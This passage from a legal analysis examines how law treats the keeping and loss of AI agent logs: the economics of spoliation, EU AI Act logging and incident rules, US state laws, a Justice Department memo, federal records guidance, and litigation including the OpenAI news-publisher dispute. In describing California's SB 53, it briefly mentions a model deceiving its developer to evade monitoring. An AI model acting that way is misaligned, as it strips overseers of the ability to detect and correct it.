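This equals 0.6 when q is 0.8. Below that, a company that cares only about the outcome of the case does better by losing the logs. With €96,000 at stake, its expected loss is €57,600 if it keeps them. If it loses them and the chance of an inference is 0.19, the rate at which judges granted severe sanctions in 2019, the expected loss falls to €28,320. Even at the 2014 rate of 0.51, it is €43,680. Grant rates are a rough guide at best because they exclude missing records that nobody discovered and cases too clear to contest.

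Tougher consequences lower the threshold.

| Assumption | Chance of a severe sanction needed to make keeping the logs worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 80% |
| An adverse inference raises the chance of liability to 0.9 | 57% |
| The court enters a default judgment | 50% |
| Lesser measures raise the chance of liability to 0.4 when there is no inference | 67% |

Requiring proof of intent lowers q. Suppose the supplier has a 0.9 chance of discovering the loss and satisfying every other condition, and a 0.5 chance of proving intent. Then q is 0.45, the chance of liability is 0.425, and losing the logs saves the manufacturer €16,800. If the supplier does not have to prove any state of mind, q rises to 0.9 and losing the logs leaves the manufacturer €4,800 worse off than keeping them. A recklessness standard like Delaware's falls between these results. On these numbers, the supplier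 would need to prove recklessness about 89% of the time to remove the incentive to lose the logs.

Dropping the intent requirement would also punish companies that lost harmless logs by accident, and the committee that drafted the 2015 amendment feared that this would lead everyone to keep too much. The trade-off may be more favourable for AI agents than it was for office email, because a single session is easy to identify and copy, and the full input to the model often has no substitute. The calculation leaves out fines, legal fees, criminal liability and damage to a company's reputation, which are further reasons not to delete.

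It also assumes that the company knows the logs are incriminating. An operator deciding whether to log at all does not yet know what the logs will contain. Suppose they incriminate the operator in half of all disputes, where its chance of liability is 0.6, and exonerate it in the other half, where the chance is 0.05. Its average chance of liability with logs is 0.325. Without logs it remains 0.2, because a company cannot have destroyed a record it never created. Logging then costs the operator an average of €12,000 more per dispute of this size, before counting benefits such as finding faults or recovering money from the developer. If fewer than about 27% of disputes produced incriminating logs, the operator would be better off keeping logs even without those benefits.

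An operator would profit most by recording everything and discarding only the bad logs, which on the same assumptions lowers its average chance of liability to 0.125. The duty to preserve makes this risky by forbidding selective deletion once a dispute is foreseeable, but it still allows the operator to record nothing. To change that choice in this example, the law would have to either require logs directly or shift the burden of proof enough to raise the chance of liability without logs from 0.2 to more than 0.325.

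## Logging and preservation duties in current law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to keep logs, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, but this requirement will not apply before December 2027. In the United States, new state laws require the developers of the largest models to report serious incidents but require little of the companies that run agents. The broadest American pressure on those companies to keep records comes from a Justice Department memorandum of December 3, 2026, which sets out what prosecutors should ask a company under investigation but creates no legal duty.

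### What a high-risk system must log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system in use.

The article prescribes exact log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For all other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. The article does not mention prompts, tool calls, reasoning traces or model versions, so a provider could argue that a log of tool names, arguments and results is enough. Such a log would not show whether the words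 "box of ten" reached the model. A regulator could reply that the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that nobody can trace an agent's error without its inputs. The regulator's argument seems stronger for agents, but the text permits either reading.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs the company controls. Under zero data retention, these are normally only the logs from the code around the model.

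Six months is about six times the usual retention period for API prompts, but the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market, so investigators who arrive in the second year may find documents describing how the system was meant to work but no logs of what it did.

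A company that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps. If the furniture manufacturer has 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million, its maximum fine would be €2.4 million. Unlike Rule 37(e), the Act also applies to a company that never created a log.

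### Which agents are high-risk

Most business agents fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make a system high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. An agent that buys hinges does not fall under any of these uses. An agent's degree of autonomy does not change its classification. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but a code does not make a system high-risk.

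The manufacturer's agent would be a high-risk system if it were used to rank job applicants. Because the manufacturer wrote the scaffolding and put the agent into service for its own use, it would probably count as both provider and deployer, and would have to design the log as well as keep it. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts systems that profile people, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling.

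The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment. The motorised folding bed from the injury example probably counts as machinery. Its agent exists for convenience, but could still be a safety component because the European Union's amended definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety.

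For machinery, however, the Omnibus stops the Act's logging rules from applying directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. These must reflect the Act's design requirements, which include Article 12, and its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. They need not reflect Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to keep logs. If the bed does need an outside assessment, its manufacturer might therefore have to keep logs while a hotel that runs the bed would not, unless the Commission also adds a logging duty for deployers.

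### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027 for products under Annex I. The Omnibus, adopted on July 8, 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. ISO/IEC 24970, the international project on AI system logging, sets out what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure the events it records. ISO circulated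 a draft in 2025, but it had not become a harmonised standard by October 2026. Until there is a harmonised standard for logging, providers have to interpret Article 12 largely for themselves.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the logs the Act requires. It is unclear how this exemption applies to software that changes every few months. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant design change, while rewording the system prompt might not. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

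### Incident reports and altered evidence

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to authorities in the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a purchasing agent ordered €96,000 of unwanted hinges, the loss would probably not qualify, even if the agent were a high-risk system.

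The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

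After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a litigation hold. If a recruitment agent had rejected every applicant over 50, for example, the provider would have to tell the authorities what it intended to do before changing the system prompt to see which sentence was responsible.

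Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the incident's causes, but it does not need their permission. Because the rule refers to investigations, it is doubtful whether it covers an engineer who simply fixes the fault, or an agent whose next run overwrites its own notes. The rule also binds the provider, although the deployer often controls the system prompt and memory files. Deployers take over the provider's Article 73 duties only if they cannot reach the provider. A requirement to copy the system's state before any change would have avoided most of these problems without delaying an urgent repair.

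Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus postponed the logging rules but not this article. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On the natural reading, providers have little or nothing to report under it before then. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2, 2025, and published a draft for consultation that September.

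The developer of the underlying model may also have a duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, these developers should keep the incident documentation for at least five years. That documentation will not include prompts deleted before anyone recognises the incident.

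### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model.

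SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it sets no retention period for activity logs. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar in scope. Large frontier developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The furniture manufacturer has never trained a frontier model, so neither law applies to it. A developer might need an operator's logs to find out whether an incident qualifies, but it would have to get them through its contract with the operator.

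Colorado's law comes closer to covering agent operators. The state's 2024 AI Act would have imposed duties on companies that use AI for important decisions about people, but the legislature delayed it and then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers and deployers covered by the new law must keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate their compliance. The law concerns decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, so it would apply to an agent that screens tenants but not to one that buys hinges. The required records, such as notices to consumers, need not include a full transcript of what the agent did.

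### The Justice Department's "reliable account" test

Attorney General Todd Blanche addressed the memorandum of December 3, 2026 to all federal prosecutors' offices. Prosecutors will use it to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, according to the Department of Justice (2026). It applies to companies of any size and in any trade. The department worked with its Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, including ordinary business software.

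A compliance programme is a company's system for preventing and detecting crimes by its own people. Prosecutors consider its quality when they decide whether to charge the company and on what terms to settle. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) sets out the memo's six principles, the fifth of which concerns records. Under it, prosecutors check whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the system, what they decided and did, which warnings they gave or received, and what the system itself did.

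The memo illustrates the test with sample questions, such as whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and third parties, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. It gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should consider whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

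Robinson illustrates the test with an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, much as the hinge agent did. The hinge dispute alone would not interest federal prosecutors. If the agent had also filed false customs declarations for imported hinges, however, they would want to know what the purchasing manager told the agent, whether anyone had warned her about it and who could have stopped the filing. They might then ask whether someone other than the engineer who built the scaffolding could reconstruct the night's events from the logs, the developer's data and the customs broker's records. If the manufacturer had chosen zero data retention and logged no model inputs itself, it would have to explain why that was sensible for an agent that could make declarations to the government.

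The other principles limit what such gaps in the records can prove. Using AI does not change the elements of an offence, and unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself make anyone criminally liable. Under most statutes, a finding that a company's controls were deficient does not by itself prove criminal intent. Companies can also earn credit for a sound programme that failed to prevent misconduct. Detection that leads to timely repair and self-reporting can "strongly support" a finding that the programme worked, according to the memo as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Without usable logs, an operator would struggle to detect an agent's misconduct early or report it accurately.

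The memo also "creates no new legal obligations", according to its cover page as quoted by Smalley, and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure". The department does not intend to become a general regulator of AI, and the task force may revise the guidance. A manufacturer that logs nothing therefore breaks no rule and pays no fine for that alone, but it risks a harsher charging decision or settlement if prosecutors investigate it for something else.

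Even so, the memo covers records that spoliation law does not. Because the "reliable account" test concerns the quality of the account, a company that never recorded its agent's inputs may fail it as badly as one that deleted them. The department took a similar approach in 2023, when it added questions about disappearing messages to its guide for evaluating compliance programmes.

The memo also draws on the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Smalley reports that the memo cites it for the idea that companies need rigorous internal controls to check that their technology works as planned and to find and fix problems quickly. The Accord could therefore influence what record-keeping prosecutors consider reasonable.

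It is uncertain how much the memo will change behaviour. Few companies ever face a federal investigation, and an operator may expect its logs to incriminate it in one as well. Privacy law also gives companies in Europe reasons to keep less data, and Robinson says the treatment of such choices is something to watch. The test will probably matter most in sectors that already deal with federal enforcement, such as banking, health care and government contracting, where legal departments read these guides closely.

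### Federal agencies as operators

Government departments also run AI, and the Federal Records Act requires them to document their decisions and "essential transactions". On August 21, 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which supervises federal record-keeping, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under NARA's guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether prompts, outputs and logs become records depends on what the agency does with them, for example whether it relies on them in a decision, circulates them or puts them into one of its systems.

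Two scenarios in the memo show what NARA counts as a record. In one, an employee asks an AI platform questions for a white paper, changes her topic and never uses the answers. The saved questions and answers are probably not records. In the other, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. Keeping the trail does not by itself make it a record, but the part that the security department extracts to investigate an employee becomes one.

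A federal agency may dispose of a record only under a schedule that NARA has approved, but it needs no such authority to discard non-records. The agency can normally delete an audit trail until someone captures it for an investigation, and by then the relevant entries may be gone. Some records also have little protection. Agencies may destroy records that they need for less than 180 days, and that satisfy no legal or financial obligation, as soon as they stop needing them. They may also destroy a record used to create a later record once the later one exists, so an AI-written draft could disappear when the final report is ready.

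Prompts held by an outside company can fall outside the Act. According to NARA's memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. NARA also treats commercial AI software as a non-record unless the agency has significantly modified it. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) describes this as an exclusion for "uses" of such programs, which is too broad because an agency's use of ChatGPT can still produce records.

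The memo lists five common uses, which are research, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. In each, a person asks for text and decides what to do with it. An AI agent that makes purchases for an agency would fit the memo poorly. The order it placed would surely be a record of an essential transaction. The prompts and tool results behind the order might count as records because the agency relied on them, or as intermediate material that the agency could destroy once the order existed. Under the second reading, someone investigating a mistaken order would lose most of the useful evidence. Agencies initially decide such questions themselves.

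Critics object to the memo's effect on public oversight. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies which create no records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from scrutiny. Marcum (2026) notes that there seems to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should be able to see the prompts given to a chatbot, just as it can learn which people helped to shape a policy, because the chatbot's answer depends on the prompt as well as on the model and its data.

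NARA's approach has a practical justification. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May, and treating every idle question as a federal record would make the important records hard to find. This justification is much weaker for agents that act, because an agency takes far fewer official actions than its staff ask questions, and each action can affect someone's rights or money. NARA could have treated the inputs behind an agent's official actions as records without extending the rule to private research.

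### The rules applied to the hinge order

| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires | Period | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logging | Lifetime of the system | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keeping the logs they control | At least 6 months | Same |
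| AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Incident report; no investigation that alters the evidence before informing authorities | Report within 2 to 15 days | Penalties under national law |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Incident report; unredacted safety documents | 15 days or 24 hours; 5 years for documents | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
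| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Incident report | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | Developers and deployers of systems for important decisions about people | Compliance records | At least 3 years | Enforcement by the attorney general |
| Justice Department memo | Nobody directly | Records that permit a reliable account | None set | Less credit in a federal investigation |
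| Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | AI material used in official business | Depends on the type of record | Criminal penalties for wilful unlawful destruction |

None of these rules would have required the furniture manufacturer to record what the model received on the night of the order, or to stop the developer's copy from expiring on day 30. Older commercial law protects more of the evidence. If the manufacturer is German, the Commercial Code requires it to keep its business letters for six years, including the agent's email accepting the new price and the supplier's reply. It would also have to keep the order documents. A court could then establish what the two companies agreed, but the manufacturer would not have to keep the system prompt, the reasoning trace or the database reply that might explain the error.

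If the manufacturer used the same scaffolding for a new agent that ranks job applicants after December 2, 2027, it would have to build event logging into that agent and keep the entries for at least six months. It could turn on the same logging for purchases with little extra work, but it would not have to.

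## Court decisions on lost and disputed AI records

Courts have dealt with several disputes over AI records that a party deleted, lost or refused to hand over. The largest is the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI in New York, where a judge ordered the company to keep even chats that users had deleted. Almost all the disputes concern people chatting with a model, not agents that act through tools. They reached a judge only because an opponent noticed that records were missing, so they are weak evidence of how often companies lose AI logs.

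The cases still help predict how a judge would treat an agent's log. According to the law firm Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, courts have applied the ordinary rules on electronic evidence to prompts and outputs, and no court has created a special standard for AI.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. It alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news organisations and authors brought similar suits, which the same court now handles together. ChatGPT's output logs are the most direct evidence of what it reproduced. The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve the logs, but OpenAI kept deleting chats that users had erased.

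Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, initially rejected the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" in January 2025, but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to preserving everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 went much further. OpenAI still had not told her whether it would set any of this data aside without a court order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that the volume of deleted chats was significant. She directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

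The order covered the data of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, whereas a litigation hold usually covers the files of the people most involved in a dispute. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. If an operator used the API on ordinary terms, OpenAI could therefore have been keeping its prompts for longer than 30 days under the order.

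OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. She declined within days, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether deletions would bias a sample, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, kept the order in force in June 2025.

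On October 9, 2025, the court approved an agreement negotiated by the parties that ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of internet domains. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product, so that they can offer a judge a narrower option than keeping everything. This should be easier for the operator of a purchasing agent than for OpenAI, because the operator can pause deletion for a single agent.

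### From 120 million logs to 20 million

The publishers asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025 the company instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. In a November letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) described one of the search methods, n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article.

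Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025). OpenAI appealed to Stein. In a memorandum filed on December 10, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing private information on this scale could not be proportionate.

Stein affirmed Wang's order on January 5, 2026, for reasons explained in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers harm the market for the publishers' work, so even chats that copy nothing can be relevant. Users' privacy interests were "sincere", but three safeguards protected them: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the data. Stein also noted that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose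 phones the police tap.

OpenAI reasonably argued that most of the 20 million chats would have nothing to do with news, but its filter would have limited the publishers to what the company's own search found. Matching runs of words would also miss close paraphrases of an article, which could replace the original for a reader as well as a copy could.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, and to negotiate with the plaintiffs over how to de-identify them and protect users' privacy. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these chats predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They can show how the model behaved without the filter.

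### What sampling and redaction did to the evidence

The 20 million logs went through several changes before the publishers could use them. The description of the excluded chats comes from the law firm Anderson Kill, and the figures for replacements and redactions come from the News Plaintiffs' (2026) July sanctions motion.

| Step | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing which chats to sample | Left out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise |
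| Sampling | Reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million |
| Replacing missing logs | Swapped over a million deleted chats, and 731,402 that hit a "processing error", for other chats |
| Removing private details | Made more than 19 billion redactions in the version of December 2025 |

Sampling alone does little harm when investigators need to know how often something happens. If one chat in 100,000 reproduces an article, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 30. However, with at least 20 billion logs, any particular chat has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so an investigator who needs to know what one agent did on one night can't use a sample.

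The replacements are a problem if the missing chats differed from the rest. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall may be more likely than other users to delete the chat. Suppose OpenAI replaced 9% of the sample, and the missing chats were five times as likely as the others to contain copied text. The true rate would be 0.91 + 0.09 × 5 = 1.36 times the rate in the sample the publishers received. A larger sample would have the same error. If the missing chats were typical, replacing them would not have biased the rate, but nobody can check whether they were typical once they are gone.

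The publishers say the replacements also left too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online while answering. The two collections from March contain no such chats, so they cannot fill this gap.

The data was at first so heavily redacted that Wang called it "unusable". She calculated that there were more than a thousand redactions per log. OpenAI had added further layers of redaction to an AI tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". The company produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers complain that even this version masks some of their own names and web domains, making their articles harder to search for.

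Redaction could do similar damage to an agent's log. If a tool masked company names, email addresses and prices in the record of the hinge order, an investigator could not tell which supplier's list the agent had read or compare the €20 on it with the €1.80 in the contract. The parties to a dispute usually know these details already, so the operator could hand over that night's log largely unredacted under a confidentiality order, which would be much harder to do with the chats of millions of strangers.

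### The motion for sanctions

The dispute over deleted logs came to center on what OpenAI could have saved. OpenAI had told the court that it had no tool for searching its output logs for the publishers' content and would have to build one. If that was true, OpenAI could only keep everything or let chats expire. If it was false, OpenAI could have searched each month's logs, kept the matches and deleted the rest, which would have helped the publishers and protected most users' privacy.

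The publishers tried to settle the point by questioning Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee chosen to testify for the company. His topics included Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on stopping models from repeating their training data. Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) found him badly prepared. He had spent between two and five hours preparing for three topics and had spoken only to lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang ordered more questioning and postponed any decision on sanctions.

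After the second session, in April 2026, the publishers filed their motion. In it, they allege that OpenAI had collected and de-identified 78 million chats by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, and had built tools to search such chats. They also accuse OpenAI of breaking the May 2025 order by continuing to delete logs. More than a million chats chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI delivered it. OpenAI has disputed the motion. Many figures and passages of testimony are redacted in the public version, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

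Some of the allegations are weaker than others. The motion alleges that OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample and in one place refers to more than two million logs, but the two separate counts it gives add up to somewhat more than 1.7 million, or about 9%. The date of each deletion also matters, because OpenAI's continuing duty under the order ended on September 26, 2025. Later deletions could still have breached the general duty to preserve evidence, especially if the parties had already chosen those chats for the sample.

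The publishers also object in their motion that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs at least 24 times, which made them unsearchable. But compressed logs are not necessarily lost, and OpenAI planned to retrieve and decompress records to create the sample, so this complaint is more about cost and delay than spoliation. The publishers have a stronger claim over the billions of chats and nearly all the API logs that they say OpenAI destroyed.

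They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work. That finding would decide one of the main factual questions in the case without a trial. They also ask for a jury instruction and their legal costs.

The publishers rely on both Rule 37(e) and Rule 37(b), which punishes disobedience of a court order. Under Rule 37(b) a judge can treat disputed facts as proven, and the motion cites New York rulings that negligence can be enough. An explicit order can therefore spare the injured party from having to prove that its opponent lost records on purpose. In the hinge dispute, a supplier that had obtained an order to preserve the night's prompts would be in a much better position than one that had only sent a letter. But a party normally has to sue before it can ask for such an order,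 and by then the developer's copy will often have been deleted.

OpenAI's spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal answer in August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. OpenAI regards the disputed conduct as routine in a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI's own chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, has entries up to October 30, 2026, and lists no ruling on the sanctions motion.

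The two sides also disagree about an earlier loss. In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data. OpenAI says the Times requested the change that wiped a temporary drive's folder structure, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again. If so, the loss would matter little under Rule 37(e), because the Times could recreate the results, whereas nobody can recreate deleted chats.

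In a separate dispute over training data, Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers in November 2025 to share their internal communications about deleted datasets with the authors suing the company, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. She rejected OpenAI's argument that the communications were privileged. A company that deletes evidence may therefore have to reveal its lawyers' discussions of the deletion.

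### The logs that the New York Times lost

The Times also lost logs from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that sent employees' prompts to OpenAI's models through the API. The Times was in much the same position as an agent operator because it used its own software with a hosted model and kept logs on its own systems.

According to Kilpatrick, the logs were lost after the newspaper's in-house lawyers had ordered a hold on them. The employee responsible believed that the system already kept logs for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. When the Times discovered the mistake, it moved the logs to storage with a 360-day limit and copied them to a second system that would keep them for ten years.

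OpenAI and Microsoft asked Wang to order the Times to hand over all the ChatExplorer logs and to provide a witness to testify about its efforts to preserve them. She refused both requests in September 2025. Rule 37(e) did not apply to the "inadvertent loss" of the logs because they were not relevant to the case. She relied on an earlier decision requiring the party seeking sanctions to show that the lost information would have supported its claim. OpenAI still accuses the Times of having "secretly deleted evidence".

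This ruling would not help the furniture manufacturer much, because the input the model received before it ordered 48,000 hinges is clearly relevant to a lawsuit about that order. The ruling would help an operator that lost the logs of an unrelated agent, or of the same agent's work for other suppliers, unless those logs might show that the fault had occurred before.

The employee's belief was wrong by nine months, and checking the setting would have revealed the error. If the logs had been relevant, Wang would have had to decide whether an instruction that nobody verified counted as a reasonable step. The same mistake could easily happen with an agent's logs, because the engineer who receives a hold notice may not know the retention setting of every system that stores them.

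### Deliberate deletion in Delaware and Alabama

*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (March 2026) arose from Krafton's purchase of a video game studio. Krafton had promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough, and the Delaware Court of Chancery found that it had intentionally undermined this payment. Romanek recounts in *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* that important evidence came from conversations between Krafton's chief executive and an AI chatbot.

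The chatbot had given him a strategy to use if the parties reached no deal. It included negotiating points, steps to secure the rights to the studio's product, and preparations for a legal defence. He then started "Project X", an internal effort to renegotiate the payment or take over the studio. Vice Chancellor Will quoted the chat at length to establish why he had removed the studio's managers.

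At trial the chief executive admitted deleting AI chat logs. Enough evidence survived to damage his case anyway, so the decision does not show what happens when a deletion succeeds, but it shows how much a prompt can reveal about a person's intentions. The purchasing manager's instruction to the hinge agent could be just as revealing, for example if she had told it to accept any price without checking the units.

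In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (May 2026), a lawyer representing an employee in federal court in Alabama filed a brief with four invented quotations from real court decisions. When the judge asked for an explanation, the lawyer denied that AI had written "a single word" of the brief. The judge ordered him to preserve and produce his ChatGPT history. According to Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs*, the lawyer then deleted the account and asked for a refund.

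The court inferred bad faith and concluded that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT invented the quotations. It publicly reprimanded the lawyer, removed him from the case, suspended him from practice before the court for six months and referred him to the licensing authorities. The judge stressed that he was not punishing the use of AI itself.

Intent was easy to prove because the lawyer acted right after receiving an order that named the records. An operator whose logs expire on a schedule takes no action that an opponent can cite as evidence of intent, and its employees may not know when the logs expire. *Miller* is therefore of little help with the losses most likely to occur with agents. Still, the two cases suggest that courts can respond firmly when a person deletes records knowing what they contain.

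### Prompts written for a lawsuit

Investigating an incident also creates AI records. Austin (2026) reports in *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* that a court ruled in May 2026 that the prompts an expert had used to select material for review were open to discovery. The parties had agreed to limit what they would exchange about experts' work, but the court held that the agreement did not protect the prompts.

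The ruling makes it risky for experts not to record their prompts. If an expert asks a model to find the important entries among a million lines of agent logs and saves only the answer, the other side cannot check whether the prompt was neutral, and the expert cannot reliably recreate the search. A judge could exclude or discount the expert's opinion even if nobody meant to hide anything.

Prompts written by lawyers have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California treated a lawyer's test prompts as confidential legal work because they revealed how the lawyer thought about the case. A party can lose this protection by using the results. In a New York case in August 2025, the court ordered the release of a full ChatGPT transcript after a lawyer had disclosed part of the conversation.

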